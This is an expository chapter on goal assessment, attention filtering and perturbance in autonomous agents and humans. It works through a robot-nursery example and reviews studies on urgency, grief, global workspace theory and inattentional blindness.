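Beaudoin and Sloman think an agent can assess its goals without reducing everything to a single number. They argue that facts can influence a decision directly, as reasons. Their example is a committee member who will not tolerate unjustified discrimination. If he recognises that a proposal involves it, he may oppose the proposal or try to change it without first calculating how bad it is.

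Beaudoin and Sloman argue that his norm need not have a hidden number attached, whether finite or infinite. An infinite number would also make differences in probability irrelevant. If discrimination had infinite negative value, a proposal with a 1 per cent chance of causing it would be exactly as bad as one with a 50 per cent chance, since both would have an expected value of negative infinity.

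They also argue that people can often put their goals only in a partial order, meaning that for some pairs, neither goal is better and the two are not equally good. For example, one goal may serve a person's health and another their friendships, with no common scale for comparing the benefits.

A small improvement to one option can show that two options are not equally good, even when a person cannot choose between them. Suppose someone cannot choose between a 60-minute swim and dinner with friends, but prefers a 70-minute swim to the 60-minute one. If the 60-minute swim and the dinner were equally good, the 70-minute swim would be better than the dinner. If the person still cannot choose between the 70-minute swim and the dinner, the 60-minute swim and the dinner are not equally good.

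Beaudoin and Sloman add that if people measured all their goals on a common scale, their preferences would be transitive, meaning that anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. They say people's preferences are not always transitive.

### The case for a single utility

A utility theorist, who ranks outcomes by a single number called utility, can answer much of this without a separate measure of urgency by letting utility depend on time. The rescue in the nursery is worth 8 if the nanny finishes by minute 4 and nothing afterwards. The student's paper is worth 70 − 5d, where d is the number of days it is late. The value of planting seeds can follow a yearly cycle, and the risk to the bicycle is the chance of theft multiplied by the loss.

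The nursery example also supports the utility theorist, because adding up the payoffs identified the best schedule. Utility can rank whole schedules, rather than ranking goals one by one as the failed rules did.

Circular preferences waste time. Suppose the nursemaid prefers rescuing a baby to recharging one, recharging one to treating an injured one, and treating an injured one to rescuing one. It has sent a nanny to recharge a baby, but switches it to the rescue, then to the injured baby, then back to the recharge. If each switch wastes a minute, the nanny has lost three minutes and is back on its original task. The nursemaid still prefers the rescue to the recharge, so it has no reason to stop switching.

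Incomplete preferences can also leave a person worse off. Someone who cannot rank the swim against the dinner might give up the 70-minute swim for the dinner, then give up the dinner for the 60-minute swim. Neither exchange goes against a preference, but they end up with a shorter swim than they had at the start. They could avoid this by remembering the longer swim and refusing to trade for anything worse. Their choice between the dinner and the shorter swim would then depend on what they had already turned down.

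The utility theorist is right that a number can represent urgency and that an agent should avoid circular preferences. Beaudoin and Sloman's appeal to how people choose is weaker than it looks, because someone who scores every option on one scale could still choose in circles if the scores varied with mood or contained random errors. Even if people do have circular preferences, that is no reason to build them into a robot.

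But much of Beaudoin and Sloman's argument still holds. A utility function ranks outcomes, as does the fixed objective of keeping as many babies well as possible, but the nursemaid must still work out what each schedule would lead to. To do that, it needs facts about particular babies and places, which a score of 8 for the rescue doesn't include. A utility theorist can put those facts in the agent's model of the world, but then the agent is using structured information as well as a number.

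An agent with a partial order can still act by rejecting every option that is worse than another available one and picking any of the rest. A designer who does not know how many minutes of swimming a dinner is worth could make up an exchange rate, but the resulting complete ranking might not be a good one. Whether rationality requires a complete ranking depends on the axioms behind utility theory, which are disputed.

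### Temporal motivation theory

Psychologists have also tried to describe human motivation with a single number. Steel and König (2006), in *Integrating Theories of Motivation*, combined several earlier theories into temporal motivation theory. They started from a simple rule about rewards, in which the appeal of an action is the chance of a reward multiplied by its size and divided by the delay. Under that rule, a reward with almost no delay would have almost infinite appeal, so later researchers changed the bottom of the fraction. Steel and König's version is:

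Utility = (Expectancy × Value) / (Z + Γ(T − t))

Expectancy is how likely the person thinks the outcome is, and value is how attractive they find it. T is the time of the reward and t is the present, so T − t is the delay. Γ measures how sensitive the person is to delay, and Z is a constant that keeps the result finite when there is no delay. The full theory also gives losses more weight than equal gains.

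The formula can explain why people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Steel and König's example is someone who plans to save a bonus but spends it when it arrives. Suppose spending the bonus is worth 100 on the day it arrives, saving it is worth 300 ten months later, and both outcomes are certain. Let Z be 1 and Γ be 1 per month. A year before the bonus arrives, spending scores 100/13, or about 7.7, and saving scores 300/23, or about 13. Four months before, both score 20. On the day itself, spending scores 100 and saving about 27.

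A formula that reduced value by a fixed percentage for each month of delay would never produce this reversal, because as the bonus approached, both scores would grow at the same rate. Steel and König report that such formulas tend to fit people's choices less well, though economists still favour them because they are closer to a purely rational model.

Muraven suggests that temporal motivation theory could provide a strong basis for choosing goals in an autonomous agent, but he also calls it relatively static. The theory leaves out how goals affect one another and how they change as the agent makes progress.

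In the nursery, if T − t is the number of minutes the nanny needs for each goal, and Z, Γ and expectancy are all 1, the rescue scores 2, the recharge about 1.7 and making space about 0.7. The nanny would then choose the best schedule. But if making space were worth 7 points, it would score about 2.3 and come first, and the nanny would miss the rescue. The formula scores each goal separately, so it does not count the loss of the rescue as a cost of making space.

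Researchers also differ in what they count as the delay. In Steel and König's formula, it is the time until the reward, but *Only a matter of time* (Janson, 2024), a study of university students preparing for exams, describes it as the closeness of a deadline. The two are nearly the same for an exam, but very different for a task that could be finished today and isn't due until next month.

### How people respond to deadlines

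People sometimes let a deadline influence them when it should make no difference. There are often good reasons to do an urgent task before an important one. The important task may be harder, the urgent one may bring its benefits sooner or more reliably, or a person may plan to do both. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) reports five experiments that tested whether people would still favour the urgent task without such reasons.

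The Press Herald newspaper described an experiment in which 124 people chose between two tasks that both involved writing product reviews. One task offered three Hershey's Kisses, which are small chocolates, and the other offered five. Almost everyone chose five. The researchers told another group that they had 10 minutes to complete the three-chocolate task and 24 hours to complete the five-chocolate task, and 31 per cent of that group chose the smaller reward. The marketing newsletter Why We Buy reports that 13.3 per cent chose the smaller reward without the deadlines, which would mean that the deadlines changed the choice of about 18 people in every 100.

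Wu describes another of the experiments, in which people chose between two tasks that differed only in label and pay. The task labelled urgent paid 12 cents and the other paid 16. Many people chose the 12-cent task, even though they had plenty of time to finish either.

These people chose an option that paid less and had no other advantage. One proposed explanation is that urgency causes discomfort, which draws attention to the deadline and away from the payoff. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that the effect is stronger in people who feel busy. It also describes a companion paper that found a distant deadline can make a task seem harder and make people more likely to put it off or give up.

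Temporal motivation theory can explain the result only if the delay in its formula is the time until the deadline. People who are very sensitive to delay would then choose the task that earns three chocolates, and the rest would choose the one that earns five. If the delay were the time until the person gets the chocolates, it would be the same for both tasks because the reviews take equally long, and everyone should choose five.

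People can also accept extra effort to finish part of a task sooner. Rosenbaum, Gong and Potts (2014), in *Pre-Crastination*, asked university students to pick up one of two buckets and carry it to the end of an alley, choosing whichever was easier. The students tended to choose the bucket closer to where they started, which meant carrying it farther. They seem to have valued picking up a bucket early, even though it was only a means to getting the bucket to the end.

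Wu's experiments with human players found the opposite bias to the mere urgency effect. Deadlines in the game limited what players could earn, whereas those in the chocolate experiment made no difference to the reward, so Wu's experiments were not a replication. In the first experiment, Wu recruited 320 people online and excluded 81, mostly for completing very few tasks. Some players arranged all six tasks before starting, while others chose one at a time. Both groups gave too much weight to points and too little to deadlines, especially those who chose one at a time.

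The players who planned ahead earned a median of 90 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 81 per cent for the others. Part of this gap may come from exclusions, since Wu removed 57 people from the planning group and 24 from the other. Wu suggests that players may have focused on points because the tasks were hypothetical and took no real effort to complete.

So the two sets of results are compatible. People may respond to a deadline that does not matter and still neglect one that does, depending on what the situation draws their attention to. Wu's second experiment found that they can also neglect how long a task takes. Players did worse when tasks took between two and eight turns than when every task took five, because they tended to choose tasks with high totals without allowing enough for their length.

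## Insistence: how a goal interrupts other thinking

Assessing a goal takes time, so an agent with many goals cannot assess them all. If the nursemaid needed 10 seconds to assess a goal and nine new goals arose each minute, it would need 90 seconds of thinking per minute and would never have time to plan a rescue. The agent also cannot use a full assessment to decide which goals to assess, because every goal would then interrupt its other thinking, whether or not the goal deserved thought.

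The agent needs to use less computation to choose which goals to deliberate about. *Mental Perturbance* (Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska, 2020) describes two mechanisms for this in H-CogAff, a design for a human-like mind by Sloman and his colleagues. One gives each goal a level of insistence, which is its power to claim attention. The other, the attention filter, lets a goal through to deliberation only if it is insistent enough. Both have to work about as quickly as reflexes, so they rely on rules of thumb and sometimes make mistakes.

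A designer might instead give the nursemaid a second processor only to assess new goals. This would help until goals arose faster than the second processor could assess them, and then it would need a filter too. It would also have to track the nursemaid's current plans, because whether a goal deserves immediate attention depends partly on what the nursemaid is already doing.

### From an event to an interruption

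An interruption happens in four steps:

1. A goal generator responds to an event by creating a goal or reactivating an old one.
2. A cheap rule gives the goal a level of insistence, as a rough estimate of its importance and urgency.
3. The filter compares the goal's insistence with a threshold.
4. If the insistence reaches the threshold, the goal interrupts deliberation. If not, the goal waits, and it may get through later if its insistence rises or the threshold falls.

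Beaudoin and colleagues give the example of a hungry agent that comes across a rare source of energy and forms the goal of approaching it. Normally this goal would be insistent enough to get the agent's attention. But if the agent is under attack, its threshold for interruption is higher, and it may not even notice that it has the goal. An agent may still reject a goal that gets its attention.

### One nursemaid and five goals

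Suppose the nursemaid assigns insistence by these rules, with numbers invented for illustration. A baby near a ditch gets 10 minus its distance from the ditch in metres. A low battery gets 10 minus the minutes of charge left. An injury always gets 6, and an area with one baby too many always gets 4. Five goals arise at about the same time.

| Goal | Insistence | Does it need attention now? |
|---|---|---|
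| Move a baby that is 1 metre from an open ditch | 9 | Yes |
| Move a baby that is 2 metres from a ditch, behind a fence | 8 | No, the baby cannot reach the ditch |
| Take an injured baby to the infirmary | 6 | Yes |
| Make space in a crowded area | 4 | No |
| Recharge a baby with 7 minutes of charge left | 3 | Yes, the recharge point is 7 minutes away |

With a threshold of 5, the top three goals get through. The baby behind the fence causes a needless interruption because the rule doesn't account for fences. The rule also leaves out the journey, so the nursemaid misses the emergency of the baby with the low battery. If the nursemaid reapplies the rule every minute, that baby's goal will reach the threshold after two minutes. By then the baby will have 5 minutes of charge left and a 7-minute journey ahead.

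Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other.

| Threshold | Interruptions | Needless interruptions | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold can avoid both errors, because the baby behind the fence has a higher insistence than two of the babies in real danger.

The best threshold depends on what the nursemaid is doing. Suppose it loses 10 points for each missed emergency and 1 point for the thinking lost to each interruption, justified or not. With thresholds of 3, 5 and 9, it then loses 5, 13 and 21 points, so the lowest is best. But if the nursemaid is guiding a nanny along the edge of a ditch, the penalty for losing its place might be 8 points per interruption. It then loses 40, 34 and 28 points with the same thresholds, so the highest of the three is best. Blocking all five goals would lose it 30 points.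 The threshold should therefore rise during critical work, even though the nursemaid will miss more emergencies.

A better rule can reduce both errors at once. If the rule gave no insistence to babies behind fences and subtracted the journey time from the charge left, the low battery would score 10, and a threshold of 5 would sort all five goals correctly. But the nursemaid would need to know where every fence was and how long every journey took. Working that out for each new goal could take nearly as long as the assessment the rule was meant to avoid.

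Experience can make a rule more accurate without making it slower. Beaudoin and colleagues suggest that a parent might learn to see certain situations as dangerous to their child, so that these situations capture the parent's attention without any calculation. They also point out that a filter could use different criteria for different situations instead of comparing a single number with a single threshold.

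### Alarm processing in a simulated warehouse

If the threshold can rise and fall, the agent needs a way to set it. Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, worked on this problem for the warehouse agent he and Long had described. Each of that agent's goals has an alarm that rises over time.

Norman wanted his agent to concentrate on its most salient goals and to consider only a few at a time. With too many goals, an agent spends most of its time on searching and bookkeeping, which he calls cognitive overload. A fixed threshold cannot prevent this. If 12 goals have alarms above 5 and the agent has time for three, a threshold of 5 lets all 12 through. Norman's design therefore adjusts the threshold to control how often alarms trigger, up to a ceiling, so that a high enough alarm can always get through.

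He wrote a prototype in the programming language Miranda and simulated a day in the warehouse, starting at 6 am on a Monday. The threshold began at 5, rose to 7.5 by 11 am and fell to 2.5 by 4 am on Tuesday. A goal with an alarm of 4 would have been blocked during the morning but could have passed the threshold in the early hours of Tuesday.

An opportunity or a danger can also affect the alarm of a single goal that is still waiting. The agent can lower an alarm too, which Norman calls mitigation, and can do so repeatedly.

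The simulated day shows that the threshold can vary over a working day without anyone setting it by hand, but not that the agent achieved more than it would have with a fixed threshold. A researcher could test this by giving both versions the same orders and counting the deadlines each missed.

An alarm usually involves more thought than insistence does, because the agent estimates in advance when it will need to start work. An alarm could have saved the baby with the low battery if the nursemaid had already known how long the journey would take. Insistence is more useful for events that give no warning.

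### Two ideas of insistence

The term comes from a 1987 paper by Sloman, in which insistence helps a motive get past a fallible filter with a variable threshold. Beaudoin and Sloman later drew on this account for the nursery. Beaudoin developed the idea in his 1994 doctoral thesis, *Goal Processing in Autonomous Agents*, where he distinguished insistence from importance, urgency and intensity. He also allowed insistence to be implicit, so an agent need not store a number for it. For example, a robot's wiring might let its smoke detector's signal interrupt anything else, without any record of how insistent that signal is.

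In his 2026 essay on luccogzest, Beaudoin defines insistence as the degree to which a motivator persistently competes for limited resources such as attention and working memory. This definition describes a motivator's effect on the mind, whereas the rule in H-CogAff estimates how important and urgent the motivator is.

A song stuck in someone's head shows the difference between insistence as an estimate of importance and urgency and insistence as the power to claim attention. Beaudoin and colleagues use it as an extreme example of something that can be insistent with no importance or urgency at all. The song's insistence is badly wrong as an estimate, but the song still has a lot of power to claim attention. Both ideas are useful, because the first explains why a designer would build insistence into an agent and the second explains what happens to the agent when the estimate is wrong.

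### Insistence, importance and intensity

Beaudoin separates several quantities that people often lump together as the strength of a desire. Besides insistence and importance, he identifies intensity, which is how strongly a motivator pushes the agent towards action. This is different from the intensity of a nanny's signal in the nursery. He also identifies executive controllability, which is how far the agent can regulate the motivator or its effects.

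He supports the distinction with clinical and everyday examples:

- Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have repeated, unwanted thoughts about harming a person they love. The thoughts are very insistent but have very low intensity, because the person is horrified by them and has little or no tendency to act on them.
- Many of the movements known as motor tics, in people with Tourette syndrome, have high intensity and are hard to control.
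- Pulling a hand away from a hot stove has high intensity, but it may not be very insistent once the hand is safe.
- Someone may judge that losing weight is important and urgent without thinking about it often or doing anything about it.

The last example is the most convincing because it involves one goal that the person plainly has. The example of obsessive thoughts is weaker evidence that a single goal can have high insistence and low intensity. The person does not want to harm anyone, so harming someone is not their goal. If the motivator is a wish to keep the loved one safe, it is both insistent and important. It may also have high intensity, since some people with the disorder repeatedly check that they have done no harm. The example still shows that a thought can keep returning without any push to carry it out.

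If the nursemaid used one number for both insistence and intensity, any goal that caught its attention would also push it to act. It would send a nanny to the baby behind the fence before it noticed the fence. With separate numbers, a goal can interrupt the nursemaid's thinking without moving any nannies.

### When a goal keeps coming back

Sometimes an agent considers a goal, decides to put it off, and finds that the goal immediately returns. Beaudoin calls this perturbance, a state in which insistent motivators disrupt or influence deliberation and would tend to do so even if the agent tried to prevent it. The agent does not have to try, so someone who has just fallen in love may be in this state while quite happy to think about nothing else.

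Suppose the goal of finding a missing baby has an insistence of 9. The nursemaid has sent a nanny to search and decides not to think about the problem for ten minutes. But the baby is still missing, so the goal generator reactivates the goal every 30 seconds. Each time, the nursemaid spends 10 seconds confirming that there is nothing new to decide and another 10 returning to its previous task. It loses 40 seconds of every minute, even though the generator, the rule and the filter are all working correctly.

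Raising the threshold to 10 would stop these interruptions, but it would also block the goal of moving a baby that is 1 metre from a ditch. The nursemaid would do better to lower the insistence of only the goal that keeps interrupting, until the nanny reports back. For that, its meta-management processes, which monitor and control its thinking, would need some influence over the rule that assigns insistence. *Perturbance*, a set of slides by Beaudoin, Hyniewska and Hudlicka, leaves open, among other questions, how a mind manages insistence.

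Perturbance does not need a mechanism of its own. Sloman and Monica Croucher, who described the state in 1981, compared it to thrashing, an unintended state in which a computer has too many tasks for its resources and spends its time switching between them. *MINDER1* (Wright and Sloman, 1997) describes a working program in which perturbance emerged from interactions between the parts. The program implements only some of the architecture and runs in a simulated world, and people may get into this state in some other way.

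Perturbance can also affect thinking without interrupting it. In Simon's theory, an interrupt suspends the current routine, whereas Beaudoin and colleagues allow a motivator to use up some of the agent's capacity while the agent thinks about something else. The motivator may also make the agent think more slowly, more carefully or in more concrete terms. For example, a worried person may finish a report but take twice as long.

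Sloman and Croucher originally called perturbance "emotion". In *Why You Can't Stop Thinking About Them*, Beaudoin says he coined the term "perturbance" in 1992 because researchers disagreed so much about what "emotion" meant. Sloman later switched to "tertiary emotion", which Beaudoin considers a mistake. He argues that researchers now use "emotion" for short episodes, whereas grief and infatuation can last for months.

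### Does making a plan help?

If insistence depends partly on whether the agent has dealt with a goal, making a plan might reduce it before the agent achieves the goal. The psychologists E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister tested a similar idea in *Consider It Done!* (2011). People who were reminded of goals they had not yet achieved had more intrusive thoughts during an unrelated reading task and did worse at solving anagrams. These effects disappeared when people first made specific plans for their goals, even though the goals were still unachieved.

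The result fits the distinction between insistence and importance, because making a plan to finish an essay does not make the essay matter less. But a plan can make a goal less urgent for the moment by setting a later time to work on it. The experiments therefore do not show whether the plan reduced insistence directly or by changing the estimate of urgency. One paper is not enough to establish how reliable the effect is.

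A designer could use the same idea in the nursemaid. Once a nanny was on its way to search for the missing baby, the rule could cut the goal's insistence from 9 to 2 and restore it if the nanny failed to report on time. This would end the repeated interruptions without raising the threshold for anything else.

### Grief

A goal can keep interrupting other thinking even when there is no workable plan for achieving it. In *Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes*, Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin (1996) used perturbance, a partial or total loss of control over attention, to explain why bereaved people find it so hard to think about anything but their loss.

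Beaudoin's *What is Grief and What Causes It to Endure?* bases its explanation on an attachment structure, a large set of preferences, expectations, plans and goal generators that a person develops through repeated interaction with someone else. Its parts are spread throughout the mind and remain when the other person dies. For example, a woman who has phoned her father every Sunday for 20 years may still form the goal of phoning him on the Sunday after his death, even though no plan could achieve it.

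On this account, grief is often a long process in which the mind reorganises itself around the loss. The mourner has a great deal to relearn, which involves thinking about the person who has died. This can reactivate the same motives and prolong the perturbance. The theory therefore explains why grief can last for months even when the mourner fully accepts the death. Acceptance changes a belief, but it does not immediately change all the goal generators that developed while the person was alive.

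Wright and colleagues present this architecture as an early stage in the search for a better one, and they do not claim that the human mind has it. Their analysis shows how a system of this kind could grieve, so it is a possible explanation of grief that still needs testing against others.

In *Commentary on "Towards a Design-Based Analysis of Emotional Episodes"*, one of several commentaries published with the paper, Lloyd gives a personal example. He was working on his response while his one-year-old daughter played with a cabinet door. He thought how terrible it would be to lose someone he loved, felt a pang of love for her, and stopped thinking about the paper. Under the 2020 definition, this would count as perturbance only if the feeling would have tended to keep disrupting his work even when he tried to continue, which a single welcome interruption does not show.

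The philosopher Margaret Boden was largely favourable to the theory. In her commentary, which Beaudoin reproduces in *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, she expects critics to object that the theory leaves out consciousness. She defends the omission partly by arguing that effects on control are at least as important to emotion as conscious sensations are. She adds that bereaved people often describe their grief in terms of such effects.

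Castelfranchi and Miceli (1996) were more critical in their *Commentary on "Towards a design-based analysis of emotional episodes"*. They questioned the concepts of perturbance and self-control, and argued that the theory reduces the role of grief to reorganising the mind and neglects its other possible functions. Grief might, for example, lead other people to offer help. Wright and colleagues' theory could include a goal of seeking comfort, but its account of reorganisation does not explain why mourners would have that goal. In *Response to the Commentaries* (1996), Wright and colleagues accept that their architecture will have to account for more phenomena and say they will try to show that it can.

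### Does an agent need a separate emotion mechanism?

Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, reject the idea that emotion is only a by-product of other mechanisms. They worked at IBM on Joshua Blue, a project to simulate a mind that learns from experience. They admired Sloman's architecture but thought it might be unworkable unless emotion had a more central role.

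Part of their argument is that a mind with several layers needs some way to coordinate them, and a designer cannot list every conflict between goals in advance. They propose a general emotion mechanism with two main quantities, arousal and valence. Arousal determines how strongly emotion affects the agent, and high arousal narrows attention. Valence marks an event as good or bad for the agent's goals. In the nursery, any sudden danger could raise arousal and make the nursemaid concentrate on fewer things, so the designer would not need separate instructions for fires, floods and fights.

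Alvarado and colleagues also cite experiments in which psychologists change people's moods and then test their thinking. Emotion affects memory, perception and attention. Good moods can improve problem solving and learning, which they say is hard to explain in terms of conflicts over resources. They add that brain injuries that impair emotion also impair judgement. This is evidence that emotion and thinking are closely connected in people, but an artificial agent might get the same benefits in another way.

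A state can emerge from other mechanisms and still have large effects. A traffic jam, for example, makes people late for work even though nobody builds it. Alvarado and colleagues took Sloman to mean that an emergent emotion has no direct effect on thought or behaviour. In later work on perturbance, Beaudoin and colleagues implicitly answer them. They say that perturbance has no function of its own, but stress that it changes deliberation and so affects what the agent does.

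The reply also accepts that some emotional mechanisms are components. H-CogAff includes alarms, which are signals with effects throughout the mind. Unlike Norman's alarms, they do not belong to particular goals. They can make the agent more vigilant or change how carefully it thinks, much as arousal does in Alvarado and colleagues' proposal. In the luccogzest essay, Beaudoin lists alarms, pain and curiosity among the mechanisms that evolution or a designer may build in. He thinks perturbance emerges from how such mechanisms interact with limited attention and memory.

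The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both would give an agent mechanisms that respond to danger and affect its thinking as a whole, and neither needs a separate component for grief. The reply is weaker on good moods, because perturbance explains how a concern can take over someone's attention but not why a good mood would help a person solve an unrelated problem. To gain this benefit, an agent would need something more than goal generators, insistence and a filter, possibly a general mechanism for valence.

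## How goals affect what becomes conscious

A goal can change what a person notices without interrupting their thinking. A traveller looking for her brother in a crowded station may spot his green coat from far away but walk past an old friend without noticing. The attention filter deals only with which goals reach deliberation. Researchers who study consciousness ask more broadly how any information, such as a goal, a sound or a memory, becomes conscious. They disagree about whether a goal can guide behaviour when the person is not conscious of it.

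### Access, experience and attention

Conscious access means that information becomes available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Felt experience is what it is like to be in a state, such as the way a toothache hurts. Some theorists think access is all there is to explain, and others think experience is something further. Attention, which is distinct from both, selects some information for more processing than the rest, and it can do so without access. For example, a flash too brief for a person to report can still draw their attention to one side of a screen, so they respond faster to whatever appears there next.

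Most experiments on consciousness depend on what people report, and a goal can change a report without changing what the person sees. Suppose a volunteer watches a noisy screen for a faint face, which appears on 100 of 200 trials. He says he sees a face on 60 of the trials with one and on 20 of those without. The experimenter then pays him for every face he finds, and the figures rise to 80 and 40. Signal detection theory, the standard method for separating sensitivity from willingness to say yes, gives him a sensitivity of about 1.1 both times. The payment made him more willing to say yes, an effect psychologists call a response bias, but didn't make him better at seeing the faces.

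### How global workspace theory works

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In his account, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as one that recognises faces and another that keeps the body upright, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Their results compete for a place in a shared workspace with very little room. The workspace broadcasts the winning result to the other processors, so speech, memory and planning can all use it. According to the theory, this broadcast makes information consciously accessible.

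Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, summarise the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long-range connections broadcast information. When an image becomes conscious, brain activity changes abruptly about a quarter of a second after it appears. The activity spreads widely, sustains itself and strengthens the circuits that first detected the image, a process they call ignition. A weaker image causes a small wave of activity that soon dies away. An image exactly at the threshold causes ignition on some trials and fades on others, with little in between. While one item occupies the workspace, another may have to wait for hundreds of milliseconds, or may never get in.

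A goal could bias the competition. The traveller's goal of finding her brother might strengthen signals from faces and weaken those from departure boards. The goal could also keep a template in her working memory, such as an image of a green coat, which gives anything that matches it an advantage. Or the goal itself could win the competition, so that she thinks, "I have to find him before the train leaves."

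These effects have different drawbacks. A general bias towards faces works whatever her brother is wearing, but it also favours strangers' faces. The template is more selective but fails if he has taken off his coat. Broadcasting the goal briefly uses up the workspace, but it lets her reason about the goal, and she may realise that she could phone him. A goal can supply a bias or a template without being conscious at the time.

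The competition also differs from the attention filter described earlier. A filter with a threshold of 5 would let through goals with insistence levels of 6, 7 and 8. A workspace with room for one item would admit only the strongest of these. It would admit even an item with a strength of 4 if nothing else were stronger and 4 were enough for ignition.

### One cycle in LIDA

LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent) is a cognitive architecture built around global workspace theory. Stan Franklin and his colleagues at the University of Memphis developed it from IDA, an earlier program that found new jobs for US Navy sailors. LIDA continually repeats the same cycle. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) estimated that one cycle takes a person between 260 and 390 milliseconds.

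Suppose the nursemaid in the robot nursery used LIDA and was searching for a missing baby. One cycle might go like this, with invented numbers for the strength of each item:

1. The nursemaid perceives a crowded area, a small shape moving behind a fence and a baby with a fairly low battery.
2. It combines these with relevant memories into a model of the current situation. None of this is conscious yet.
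3. Small processes called attention codelets search the model, each for its own kind of content, and put what they find forward for the competition. The crowding has a strength of 5, the shape 4 and the battery 3. The goal of finding the baby has created a codelet that adds 3 to anything that might be the baby, which raises the shape to 7.
4. The shape wins, and the nursemaid broadcasts it to the rest of the system.
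5. The broadcast activates stored actions that suit the situation, and the nursemaid chooses one of them, sending the nearest nanny to look.

The broadcast also lets the agent learn from the event. A few cycles later, the nursemaid reports that the shape is a ball. The codelet stops adding 3, and the crowding wins the next competition. Without the goal, the nursemaid would have dealt with the crowding first and might have lost sight of the shape.

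LIDA can also broadcast a goal itself. Franklin based this design on William James's account of voluntary action. One process proposes an option, such as moving a baby to Area 1, by bringing it into the workspace. Another process may then win the competition for broadcast with an objection, such as that Area 1 is full, and a further process may support the proposal. If no objection arrives before a timer runs out, the agent adopts the proposal as a goal. Conscious access makes objections possible, because a process with information about Area 1 can object only to a proposal that has reached it.

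LIDA shows that a program can combine goals and a workspace in this way, but it is not evidence that people do. Franklin called such programs functionally conscious, meaning that they have the mechanism, and did not claim that they feel anything.

### What people notice during a task

The clearest evidence that a task affects what people notice comes from inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible while attending to something else. In *How not to be Seen*, Steven Most and colleagues (2001) showed people black and white shapes moving around a screen. People had to count certain movements by the shapes of one colour and ignore the shapes of the other. Several trials in, an unannounced cross moved across the screen.

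People were more likely to notice the cross the more it resembled the shapes they were counting and the less it resembled those they were ignoring. More than nine in ten people noticed it when it was the same colour as the counted shapes, but fewer than one in ten did when it was the colour of the ignored shapes. Whether people noticed a white cross therefore depended on which shapes they were counting, even though both groups watched the same kind of display.

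People did not always notice an object that stood out. In another of the experiments, the cross was bright red and everything else was black or white. It stayed on the screen for five seconds, and nearly 30 per cent of people missed it.

*Setting sights higher* (Most, 2013) found that people can also tune their attention to a category of meaning, and that this affects whether they notice an unexpected object. A simple filter for brightness or colour could explain the earlier results but not this one, so people must analyse to some extent what an object is before they notice it. The influence of the task also seems easier to establish than differences between people. *The influence of attention set, working memory capacity, and expectations* (Kreitz and colleagues, 2015) describes noticing as strongly dependent on the observer's goals, while the evidence that some individuals are more prone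 to inattentional blindness is mixed.

But people might see the cross and forget it before the experimenter asks. The Psychonomic Society's *Wide awake and seeing nothing* describes an experiment that makes this explanation less likely. Four black and four white letters moved around a screen for 14 seconds, and people counted how often the white ones crossed the middle. After a grey cross appeared on the fourth trial, the researchers asked people what they had noticed, which should have made them watch for other unexpected objects. People still missed later objects of a different kind, even though the researchers asked after each one. In another version, the researchers told people to report anything unexpected while it was still on the screen, and some still failed to. People seem to miss objects when they expect the wrong thing, much as they do when they expect nothing.

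Response bias is harder to rule out. Some people may glimpse something and decide that it doesn't count as noticing. In more recent experiments, people who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance when they had to guess facts about the object, such as which side it had been on. Either they had some access to it and were reluctant to say so, or the information guided their guesses without access, as in blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the visual parts of the brain and can guess where an object is while reporting that they see nothing.

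The experiments show that a task changes what people report, most likely because it directs attention, which affects access. They do not show that people who missed the cross had no experience of it.

### Images that match working memory

In the experiments by Most and colleagues, the task could have acted as a general bias or as a template. Gayet, Paffen and Van der Stigchel tested the template more directly in *Information Matching the Content of Visual Working Memory Is Prioritized for Conscious Access* (2013). People memorised a colour for a later test. While they held it in mind, the researchers showed a coloured target to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern to the other. The pattern hides the target at first, often for several seconds. People pressed a key to show where the target was as soon as they could see it.

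Across five experiments, targets that matched the remembered colour reached awareness sooner than targets that did not. The remembered colour did not indicate the target's position, so people couldn't have used it to choose the right key. A simple response bias is therefore less likely than if they had only reported whether they saw something.

The method still measures the time until a key press, which includes everything from the first trace of the target to the movement of the finger. A person holding red in mind might need less evidence before trusting a reddish glimpse, or might respond faster once the target was visible. Comparing these results with responses to unhidden targets can help, because if people were simply responding faster, they should do so there too. The comparison cannot fully rule out a difference in caution, since people have little reason to doubt a target in plain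 view. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a template speeds up access, but weaker evidence about how much of the speed-up happens before the person sees anything. They also tested a remembered colour, which is only one part of what a goal contains.

### When relevance makes no difference

If goals always decided what became conscious, people would not see anything irrelevant to their task. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) varied task relevance in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Supporters of the two theories had agreed on their predictions in advance. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expected the important activity to be at the back of the brain.

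The consortium recorded brain activity from 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols. Each block of trials had two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, and people pressed a button when either appeared. The other faces and objects were relevant in that block because people had to check whether they were targets, while the letters and symbols were irrelevant. Every image stayed on the screen for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

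Each image appeared for long enough that people could see it clearly, so they were presumably conscious of the irrelevant images too. The consortium varied which images were relevant to separate brain activity that accompanies seeing from activity that comes from doing the task. If a frontal area responds to faces only when faces matter to the task, the response may have more to do with the decision than with consciousness.

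The results challenged both global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Frontal areas carried some information about what people saw, as global workspace theory predicts, but little about certain features of the images. Supporters of global workspace theory had also expected a new burst of ignition when an image disappeared, but this was mostly absent. Integrated information theory had predicted lasting synchrony within the back of the brain, which the consortium did not find.

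The experiment was not designed to test whether a goal can bring something into consciousness, and it can't answer that question. But it does suggest that a clear image with nothing to compete against becomes conscious whatever the goal. Goals have a large effect when several things compete, as with the moving shapes, or when the signal is weak, as with the hidden colours.

### Goals change how the brain encodes what it perceives

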